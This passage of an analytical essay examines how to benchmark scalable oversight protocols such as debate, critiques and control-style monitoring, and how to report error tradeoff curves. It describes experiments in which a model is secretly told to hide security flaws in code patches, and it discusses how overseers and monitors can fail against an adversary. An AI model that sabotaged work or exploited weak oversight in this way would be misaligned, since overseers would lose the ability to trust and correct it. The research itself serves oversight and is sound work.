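| Assistant compute | Calls and tokens (the units of text that models process) for critics and consultants | Several tries at a question often beat one |
| Training compute | Training steps, and the number of models in training | A protocol may look weak because its models have learned less |
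| Human time | Minutes of work by people, including any who write critiques | A protocol may look cheap because nobody counted the helpers |
| Information | Source texts, test results and tools available to the judge | Debate may win by passing on a document the judge could have read |
| Adversary's attempts | Tries or training steps before the adversary submits its work | A protocol may look safe because its adversary searched less |

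Control evaluations cap whatever trusted resource is scarce, such as human review. Without a cap, the best safeguard would be for people to read everything, which few developers could do. In scalable oversight the scarce resource is the judge's effort, so that is the natural thing to hold equal first. Some theorists already design protocols around limited judge effort. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal protocols in which a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim.

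But a protocol can also save judge effort by trusting the assistants. The imaginary OpenTrust protocol needs no judge effort. A more serious example is disagreement resolution, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes as an alternative to debate. Two models look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge mostly has to confirm what they agree on. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with standard debate. The researchers assume, however, that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. In their formal model, a judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, even a wrong one. A benchmark that caps judge effort therefore also needs an adversarial test, or the protocol that trusts its assistants most will tend to score best.

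### Overseer work and training compute in the word game

In the CodeNames experiment, critiques used fewer word comparisons than consultancy but more compute per training step. With a flawless overseer, the basic protocol used an average of 8.96 word comparisons per clue, consultancy 4.52 and critiques 2.25. But a training step under critiques took about twice the compute of a consultancy step, because the critic was also being trained. These figures can be combined with the number of training steps that *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports for reaching a true score of 2.7 to give a rough estimate of total comparisons and compute.

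| Protocol | Steps to reach 2.7 | Comparisons per clue | Overseer work (steps × comparisons) | Compute, in consultancy steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | 8.96 | 448 | 50 |
| Consultancy | 200 | 4.52 | 904 | 200 |
| Critiques | 300 | 2.25 | 675 | 600 |

(The compute figure for the basic protocol assumes that its steps cost the same as consultancy steps.)

Critiques needed about a quarter less overseer work than consultancy but three times the compute, so a developer's choice between them would depend on whether reviewers or compute were scarcer. The basic protocol needed the least of both, but only because this overseer has no flaws. The difference in overseer work is uncertain, since the step counts are approximate and the two protocols performed about equally for the same overseer work late in training. The difference in compute is much larger and probably real.

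By the same measure, the basic protocol and consultancy used almost the same amount of overseer work over their full training runs (about 3,010 and 3,040), although the basic protocol had half as many steps. Critiques used about 1,510, so they were at a disadvantage if overseer work is what should be held equal.

Protocols also differ in how fast the overseer's work grows with the task. The basic overseer goes through all the good and bad words, so doubling the board would roughly double its work. With critiques, the work depends only on the number of critiques, which stayed at three. The researchers therefore expect critiques to be relatively more efficient on larger boards. A benchmark of short tasks could underrate a protocol whose main advantage is that the judge's work doesn't grow with the task.

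### What the extra calls buy in debate

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, but it also used more model output. The judge sees an answer and two speeches under consultancy, compared with an answer, the critic's opening statement and four speeches under debate.

Elasky and colleagues removed the speeches to test whether they mattered. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.846 without speeches and 0.833 with them, a difference well within the noise. In all three successful pairings, the short and long versions of debate led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of items.

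Without speeches, debate needs only two outputs before the verdict, one fewer than consultancy, and with the larger Qwen pair it still clearly beat consultancy under both judge prompts. This helps rule out the extra calls as the explanation for debate's lead. But counting outputs ignores their length, and a critic may do a lot of reasoning before its opening statement. The researchers also warn that the result applies only to verdicts at test time. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

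The other control added a second consultant so that consultancy would match debate in answer-generation compute. Each consultant wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's. Adding more one-sided advocacy evidently doesn't make it more useful by itself. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and for the smaller pair it fell from 0.694 to 0.638, a significant drop.

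The researchers call this test preliminary, and it covers only two pairings on contest programs. It also matches compute across different tasks: the second consultant gives the judge a new program to assess, whereas a critic checks the existing one. A closer control would give the critic's share of compute to the judge, who could reason for longer or take a vote over several independent verdicts. Another version of the protocol may also do better, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that an earlier debate study found double consultancy to be its strongest baseline.

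### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Researchers studying multi-agent discussion have matched compute more closely. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models discussed each question for three rounds. They beat a single model by 3.3 points on grade-school maths, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. The advantage disappeared against a vote over nine independent answers, which won by 2.3 points on the common-sense questions. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange, much as most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement.

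Nine answers match three models over three rounds in the number of calls, but not in tokens, because the models in a discussion also have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the difference. Suppose that $K$ models talk for $T$ rounds, with a prompt of $c$ tokens and answers of $\ell$ tokens, and that each model reads the others' latest answers. The discussion then costs as much as

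$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

independent answers. With three models, three rounds and a prompt as long as an answer, $k$ is $9 + 12 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 15$.

A comparison with unequal resources can still settle whether a protocol helps if the imbalance works against the conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is that a claim of benefit needs a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resource, while a baseline that uses no more is enough to rule a benefit out. The negative result in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* is therefore convincing, because the vote did equally well with fewer tokens. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports a positive result, in which a discussion method with a memory and confidence estimates beat nine samples on all three models tested. That baseline was fair in number of calls but may have used far fewer tokens, so the result doesn't yet show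 that discussion is the better use of compute.

The other evidence mostly favours sampling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the system was compared with repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not be typical. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that discussion among ten small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each model correct itself, for equal or lower accuracy. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

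None of these experiments tests debate before a judge. In multi-agent discussion, every participant tries to answer the question, and no weaker party has the final say. A vote over the stronger model's answers may well produce a better answer, but it doesn't help a supervisor decide whether to trust that answer. If the model consistently makes the same mistake, or deliberately hides a flaw, the vote will repeat the error.

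The theory doesn't carry over directly to debate with a judge either. Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each participant counts every answer it reads as a vote, so its belief in the correct answer stays the same on average, however long the discussion lasts. A debate judge is supposed to weigh the arguments instead, and if true claims are easier to support than false ones, its belief should move towards the truth.

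The practice of matching compute carries over from control evaluations to oversight benchmarks. When the judge already has the problem and the whole program, the judge could in principle work out any fact about the program that a critic points out. The critic contributes the work of finding those facts, so the fair comparison is with a judge who gets more compute to do that work alone.

### Counting people's time

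In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) matched effort in an experiment with people. Some participants answered exam questions, while others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants read two answers and two critiques before answering.

On school maths questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for plain answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. But each answer at the last level takes five pieces of work, and a vote over five plain answers was right 81.8% of the time. At equal effort, the gain from critiques of critiques shrinks from 24 points to 9. On civil service exam questions, it shrinks from 16 points to 2, or little more than one question in a set of 64.

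This comparison treats every piece of work as equal effort, but the recorded times sometimes differed. On Chinese reading questions, a plain answer took 17.8 minutes, a critique 13.9 and a critique of critiques 10.3. The full chain therefore took about 74 minutes, compared with 89 for five plain answers, and it was more accurate (84.4% against 79.7%). Critiques look better here when effort is measured in minutes rather than pieces of work.

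If a model writes the lower levels, assistant compute can grow while human time stays the same. Wen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write the answers and critiques for harder maths questions. People alone were right 43.8% of the time. They reached 68.8% when they could read two of the model's answers, and 70.3% when they could also read its critiques. A further level of critiques lowered accuracy to 65.6%. People spent 21 to 25 minutes per question in every condition, so human time was roughly equal while the model did more work at each level. Most of the improvement came with the model's answers, which were 63.3% correct without human help, and the critiques added little for the extra compute.

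### Information and the choice of tasks

Many debate experiments weaken the judge by hiding information, such as the article the questions are about. AISI recommends a version of this for benchmarks, in which the judge doesn't see everything the model did. Jiang and colleagues consider missing information a poor stand-in for missing ability. A judge who lacks ability may have every relevant document and still fall for a sophisticated falsehood.

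Both kinds of test are useful, since real supervisors often can't read everything. But an experiment that withholds information should include a judge who gets all of it, because a protocol for passing on a document's contents is worth little if developers can simply hand over the document. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of a small model each received only part of the evidence for a four-way choice. After discussion, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

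Under AISI's criteria for control settings, the main task should be one that the strongest models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse. Otherwise, the blue team could give all the work to a weaker model that it trusts. That would be safe and almost as useful, but the experiment would not test the safeguards.

An oversight benchmark needs a similar gap. If the judge can already assess the work alone, every sensible protocol will score well and there will be little to compare. The grade-school maths experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had this weakness.

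The criterion needs one change, though, because AISI's version is about doing the task, while a judge has to check answers. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped the larger Qwen pair, where the gap in solving ability was 8.5 percentage points, but not the smaller pair, where it was 13.2. The gap between the critic's and the judge's ability to classify answers matched the results better. Benchmark designers should therefore measure how well the judge assesses the stronger model's answers without help, and discard tasks where it does nearly as well as the critic.

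Another of AISI's criteria for control settings is that the side task shouldn't require tools that the main task doesn't need, because the blue team could then flag any use of those tools. Similarly, wrong answers in an oversight benchmark shouldn't share a superficial sign, such as unusual length, that lets the judge reject them without checking the content.

### One budget or several

Any fixed budget favours some protocols over others. In the word game, a limit of three comparisons per clue would barely affect critiques but severely weaken the basic protocol. A designer who knew the limit in advance could also tune a protocol to it. The ranking might not hold for a developer with more reviewers or less computing power.

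Experimenters can answer this objection by reporting results at several budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) does this for questions that require several linked facts. It compares one model working alone with a debate in which two copies answer, criticise each other and pass everything to a model that chooses the final answer. Both setups had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two question sets.

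| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

A test at 100 tokens alone would have favoured debate by 8 points, and one at 1,000 would have favoured the single model by 3. The full range suggests that debate leads only at very small budgets and that the choice of protocol hardly matters at large ones. Even the lead at 100 tokens is doubtful. It comes mostly from the two Gemini models, whose thinking the researchers could measure only approximately, and Tran and Kiela say that models produce almost no useful reasoning at that limit. Models could also use fewer tokens than the limit allowed, and the single model used much less of its allowance. A benchmark should therefore report both the limit and the number of tokens each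 protocol used.

Testing at several levels of judge effort multiplies the work an experiment requires, which is manageable with model judges but may be impractical with human ones. A study that can test only one level should choose a realistic one and announce it before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the level at which a favoured protocol wins. It should still measure the other resources each protocol uses, since another developer may be short of one of those instead.

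## Whether to report one score or a tradeoff curve

Even when two protocols have equal budgets, one may look safer only because its judge is stricter. A judge who rejects anything slightly doubtful will approve little bad work but will also reject a lot of good work. Experimenters need to measure both error rates at several levels of strictness to distinguish a discerning judge from a strict one.

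### From a threshold to a curve

Suppose the judge gives each piece of work a probability $p$ of being good, and the developer approves it when $p$ is at least some threshold $t$. Two error rates then depend on $t$:

$$a(t) = \text{share of bad work with } p \ge t, \qquad r(t) = \text{share of good work with } p < t$$

The false acceptance rate is $a$ and the false rejection rate is $r$. With a threshold of zero, the judge approves everything, so $a = 1$ and $r = 0$. As the threshold rises, $a$ falls and $r$ grows, and plotting the pairs gives a curve. If the judge's probabilities are unrelated to quality, the curve is the straight line $a + r = 1$. The better the judge, the closer the curve comes to the point where both error rates are zero.

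Experimenters can draw this curve without any extra judging if they saved the judge's probabilities. But the curve is only as informative as those probabilities. The gpt-oss judge that invented a special rule for $n = 0$ approved the broken program with a confidence of 0.99, so only a threshold above 0.99 would have rejected the program.

Suppose protocol A accepts 5% of bad work and rejects 30% of good work, while protocol B accepts 15% of bad work and rejects 5% of good work. With only one point per protocol, we can't tell whether A is any different from B with a stricter judge. A could even be worse. If raising B's threshold cut its false acceptances to 5% while it rejected only 20% of good work, there would be no reason to use A.

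A single point is enough when a protocol reduces one error without increasing the other, as debate roughly did in Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much harm each error does.

### What each error costs

Let $\pi$ be the share of work that is bad, and let a false acceptance cost $c$ times as much as a false rejection. The expected cost per item, measured in false rejections, is

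$$C = c\,\pi\,a + (1-\pi)\,r$$

If 20% of the work is bad, the two protocols cost

$$C_A = 0.01c + 0.24, \qquad C_B = 0.03c + 0.04$$

When both errors count equally, A costs 0.25 and B costs 0.07. The costs are equal at $c = 10$, and above that A is cheaper. In general, A is the better choice once

$$c > \frac{(1-\pi)(r_A - r_B)}{\pi\,(a_B - a_A)}$$

The usual scores don't show that there is a choice to make:

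| Measure | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 93% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Cost, if both errors count equally | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Cost, if a false acceptance counts 20 times as much | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Approving everything would be 80% accurate, which is more accurate than A. Yet a developer who thinks a false acceptance is 20 times as bad as a false rejection should choose A. Accuracy sets $c = 1$, so anyone who ranks protocols by accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious. Youden's J, which equals $1 - a - r$, also fixes their relative weight. Ranking by it amounts to setting $c = (1-\pi)/\pi$, or 4 in this example.

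The break-even value of $c$ also depends on how common bad work is. If half the work is bad, A becomes the better choice at $c = 2.5$. If only 1% is bad, a false acceptance has to be about 250 times as bad as a false rejection, because most of the extra work A rejects is good. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. This produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, which may outnumber the correct alarms.

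The formula works on real results too. For Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, debate was better than showing it the bare answer unless a false acceptance costs more than about eight times a false rejection. (That figure is rough, since the two conditions differed by only about three false acceptances.)

A developer who has settled on a price can also work out where to set the threshold. Approving work that is good with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $c(1-p)$, and rejecting it costs $p$. Approval is therefore cheaper when

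$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This gives a threshold of 0.5 when the errors count equally and about 0.91 when $c$ is 10. It assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate, so that, for example, 90% of the work the judge rates at 0.9 is good.

### Putting the adversary on one axis

Both error rates discussed so far come from the same ordinary work. A control-style tradeoff curve instead uses separate runs at each level of strictness, one with the red team's model to measure safety and one with an ordinary model to measure usefulness.

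The two runs can lead to different decisions. Suppose A approves 10% of the adversary's bad work and B approves 60%, while both treat good work as before. If the adversary slips bad work into one task in five, the break-even price falls from 10 to 2. A developer who had measured only honest mistakes would choose B at any price below 10, but the adversary's results justify choosing B only below 2.

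The ordinary and adversarial runs have to use the same threshold. Otherwise, experimenters could measure safety with a strict judge and usefulness with a lenient one, and report a combination that no real system achieves. The adversarial run also takes much more work to repeat. Experimenters can rescore saved outputs at a new threshold, but an adversary trained against a lenient judge might have produced different work for a strict one. Rescoring therefore tends to make the protocol look safer than it would be against an adversary trained at the new threshold. Results also vary with the adversary's strength, so each curve describes a protocol facing one particular adversary.

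### A critic that finds more and invents more

Oversight researchers have published tradeoff curves before, though usually with no adversary. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. The critics that caught more bugs also reported more bugs that weren't there, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real fault but also more likely to include a false or trivial one.

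The researchers turned this into an adjustable setting. For each program, the system generated 28 possible critiques and picked the one that maximised

$$\text{reward model score} + m \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

The reward model predicts how highly people would rate a critique, and $m$ sets how much the system favours longer ones. Four values of $m$ gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five complaints. Plotting how thorough the critiques were against how often they contained spurious complaints gave a curve.

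The curve helped with two comparisons that a single score would have obscured. CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT but made fewer spurious complaints, so neither was simply better. People working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious complaints than any setting of the models alone at the same thoroughness. These people often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

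McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best for training, because finding out would have required collecting a separate set of human ratings and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. A curve shows a developer the available options, but choosing one still requires knowing how much harm each error does, and nobody had measured that.

Their curve is also limited to bugs that human graders had already caught, so it gives no information about bugs that people miss. Missed bugs also make $\pi$ hard to estimate. When a second contractor rerated answers that a first had called flawless, 6% received a much lower rating. When contractors had a critique to help them, they found a serious problem in 24%, but that sample included only answers in which the critic had reported one.

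### Choosing the error rate first

Developers can also choose an acceptable error rate and let the system find the strictness that meets it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 300 real issues from open-source software projects, taken from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with little, moderate or considerable effort. On about half the issues, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The other two patches were always honest, and the minimal one served as a safe default.

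Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each saw only four random files from the project. The system then deployed the patch with the highest value of

$$u - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{10} \left| q_j - q_j^{\text{default}} \right|$$

Here $u$ measures the effort spent on the patch, $q_j$ is reviewer $j$'s score for it, and $\lambda$ sets the strictness. The sum grows with any difference from the default's scores, so it also penalizes a patch that reviewers liked much *better* than the default.

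After each issue, the system adjusts its strictness:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.3\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the deployed patch was sabotaged and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate of sabotage, and $\lambda$ never goes below zero. With a target of 5%, each sabotaged patch raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each clean one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 clean patches to offset one sabotaged patch.

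The guarantee follows from this rule. If the sabotage rate stayed above the target, $\lambda$ would keep rising until it reached some level $\bar\lambda$ at which the system always chooses the default, which by assumption does no harm. Starting from $\lambda_0$ and adjusting in steps of size $\eta$ (0.3 here), the average loss over $N$ tasks can't exceed

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{N}$$

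The second term shrinks as the tasks accumulate. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the tasks.

In the experiment, the actual rate of sabotage stayed within 3 to 4 points of the target. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of issues the system would solve if it ignored the reviewers and chose at random between the thorough patch and the default, with the odds set to produce the same rate of sabotage. This share is calculated from the published results.

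| Target | Sabotaged patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

Choosing by the reviewers' scores gained between 0.3 and 1.2 points over choosing at random, or one to four issues out of 300. All six results are above the random line, but they aren't independent, because they reuse the same patches and scores. Overman and Bayati conclude that weaker overseers "successfully constrain" a stronger agent. The system did hold sabotage near the target, but it seems to have done so mainly by falling back on the default, and much less by telling sabotaged patches from honest ones.

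Meeting the target is therefore weak evidence that the overseers are good. The system can always fall back on the default, so it could meet the target even with very poor overseers, as long as their scores differ enough for the penalty to work. The overseers' quality shows only in how much useful work remains, which a benchmark that reported the sabotage rate alone would not measure.

The method also requires feedback after each task on whether the deployed patch was sabotaged. Consistent errors in this feedback, unlike random ones, don't average out. If later inspection missed half of the sabotage, the system would hold the recorded rate at 5% while the true rate could be 10%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that exact feedback is often unavailable, and that controlling a long-run average is a poor way to prevent rare catastrophes.

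These results don't quite form a control-style curve either, because safety and usefulness are both measured in the same adversarial run. A sabotaged patch that passes the tests counts as a solved issue. With an honest model, the system would record no losses, $\lambda$ would fall to zero, and the developer would get the thorough patch every time. The 14.3% solved at the 5% target therefore measures usefulness under frequent attack, and the system would lose much less usefulness in ordinary use.

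The tradeoff also varied between tasks. In a text adventure game, where nobody told the agent to misbehave, a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another game, the same target cut them from 30% to 12%, but the average reward fell from 435 to 343. A curve from one task may be a poor guide to how much reward a safer agent loses in another.

### The case for one number

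A single score ranks protocols, which curves often can't do. If one protocol is better with a strict judge and the other with a lenient judge, their curves cross and neither is better overall. To decide whether a new protocol is an improvement, researchers would have to argue about which part of the graph matters, and each could choose the part that favoured their own protocol.

Training also uses only one part of the curve. If a developer rewards every answer that the judge rates above 0.5, the error rates at a threshold of 0.9 don't affect what the model learns. If the reward is the judge's probability itself, there is no threshold, and a measure such as ASD, which uses that probability directly, is closer to what training does.

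These are good reasons to report a headline number, but they don't favour accuracy over other measures. A benchmark could instead report the expected loss, given stated weights for the two kinds of error and a stated share of bad work. That would still rank the entries, and readers could see which weights were used. Readers who disagreed with the weights would need the two error rates to recalculate the score, so the benchmark should report those too.

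A common compromise is to report the area under the curve, which averages performance over all thresholds. This avoids having to choose a single threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no developer would use, such as those that reject most good work.

### How much data a reliable curve needs

The strongest practical argument for a single score is that it needs less data than a curve. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) measured the difference for another kind of curve, which plots accuracy against compute. A model answers a question several times, a verifier picks the answer it scores highest, and the curve shows how accuracy changes with the number of answers.

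For 100 exam questions with up to 64 answers each, 6,400 answers are enough to estimate the whole curve without bias. A standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every part of the curve is within about 3 points of the truth. A more efficient method needed 79,133 on average.

Most people use such a curve to pick its best point, so the guarantee has to cover all the points at once. Each point contains some chance error, and the one that looks best probably looks better than it is because of that error. A separate 95% interval for each point doesn't account for this. The same problem arises when a developer uses an error-rate curve to pick the threshold with the lowest measured loss.

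But the figures of Sarkar and Baichoo don't carry over to error-rate curves, where every threshold uses the same set of judgments. A standard result that they use for one of their other curves, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, applies here directly. If the benchmark contains $n$ bad items, drawn independently from the kind of work the developer cares about, then with probability $1-\delta$ the whole false-acceptance curve lies within

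$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. Getting within 5 points at 95% confidence takes 738 bad items. For a single threshold chosen in advance, with a false-acceptance rate near 5%, the usual approximation gives only about 75.

Existing oversight benchmarks are too small for precise curves. The larger Qwen model wrote roughly 257 wrong programs, enough to estimate the whole false-acceptance curve to within about 8.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 45 wrong answers on the 120 puzzles, which widens the margin to 20 points. Estimating the false-rejection curve also requires enough correct answers. Differences between two protocols are easier to detect than these margins suggest, because both protocols judge the same items and some of the error cancels.

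Oversight benchmarks can get some of the saving that Sarkar and Baichoo found. In their data, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variation at the largest number of answers. Their method returns to every question repeatedly, so that variation doesn't make its estimate less precise. Experimenters could similarly run the judge several times on every item. The added precision would apply only to those items, so a developer who wanted to know about new work would still need more items.

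### A few points fixed in advance

Experimenters can avoid much of this expense by choosing a few operating points before the test. They might report how much good work each protocol rejects at false-acceptance rates of 20%, 5% and 1%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends reporting how much bad behaviour monitors catch at a chosen rate of false alarms.

To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters should set each protocol's thresholds on one set of items, freeze them, and measure both error rates on another. Setting the thresholds on the test items would make the protocols look better than they are. The false-acceptance rates on the test items won't match the targets exactly, so the experimenters should report the measured rates.

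Reporting three points on the curve, fixed in advance, requires only about 50% more data than reporting one, using a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The red team can also prepare a separate attack for each of the three thresholds, which is seldom feasible for a whole curve. The benchmark can still produce a ranking if one point is named as the main result, such as the false rejection rate at a 5% false acceptance rate.

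Confirming a very low error rate still takes many test items. Even if the judge approves no bad items, a benchmark needs about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that the false-acceptance rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If an adversary produces the items, they would have to be separate attempts, not copies of one trick.

A protocol can also limit false acceptances by design. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the judge accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. That limit has to hold whatever the model has said before, because the model's answers can influence which questions come next. As an invented example, suppose each check lets through at most 40% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. Three checks reduce false acceptances to at most 6.4%,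 but raise false rejections to about 14% if the mistakes are independent. The number of checks then acts as the threshold, and a benchmark can test whether the limit holds.

Points chosen in advance may suit few developers, because developers will weigh the two errors differently. Publishing the judge's probability and the correct answer for every item largely solves this for ordinary work, because anyone can then calculate the error rates at another threshold. Overman and Bayati did something similar when they saved the reviewers' scores and replayed the same run at each target.

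Benchmarks should also report the false acceptances at each operating point as a share of bad work, and state separately how much of the test work was bad, so that a developer with a different mix can work out what to expect. In a further experiment, Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through and later lowered it again. During the high-sabotage period, a majority vote of the reviewers with a slowly adapting threshold let through sabotage on 18.2% of tasks, against a target of 5%. Their own method let it through on 6.1%. Even a judge with constant error rates would approve four times as much bad work after such an increase, because there would be four times as much of it.
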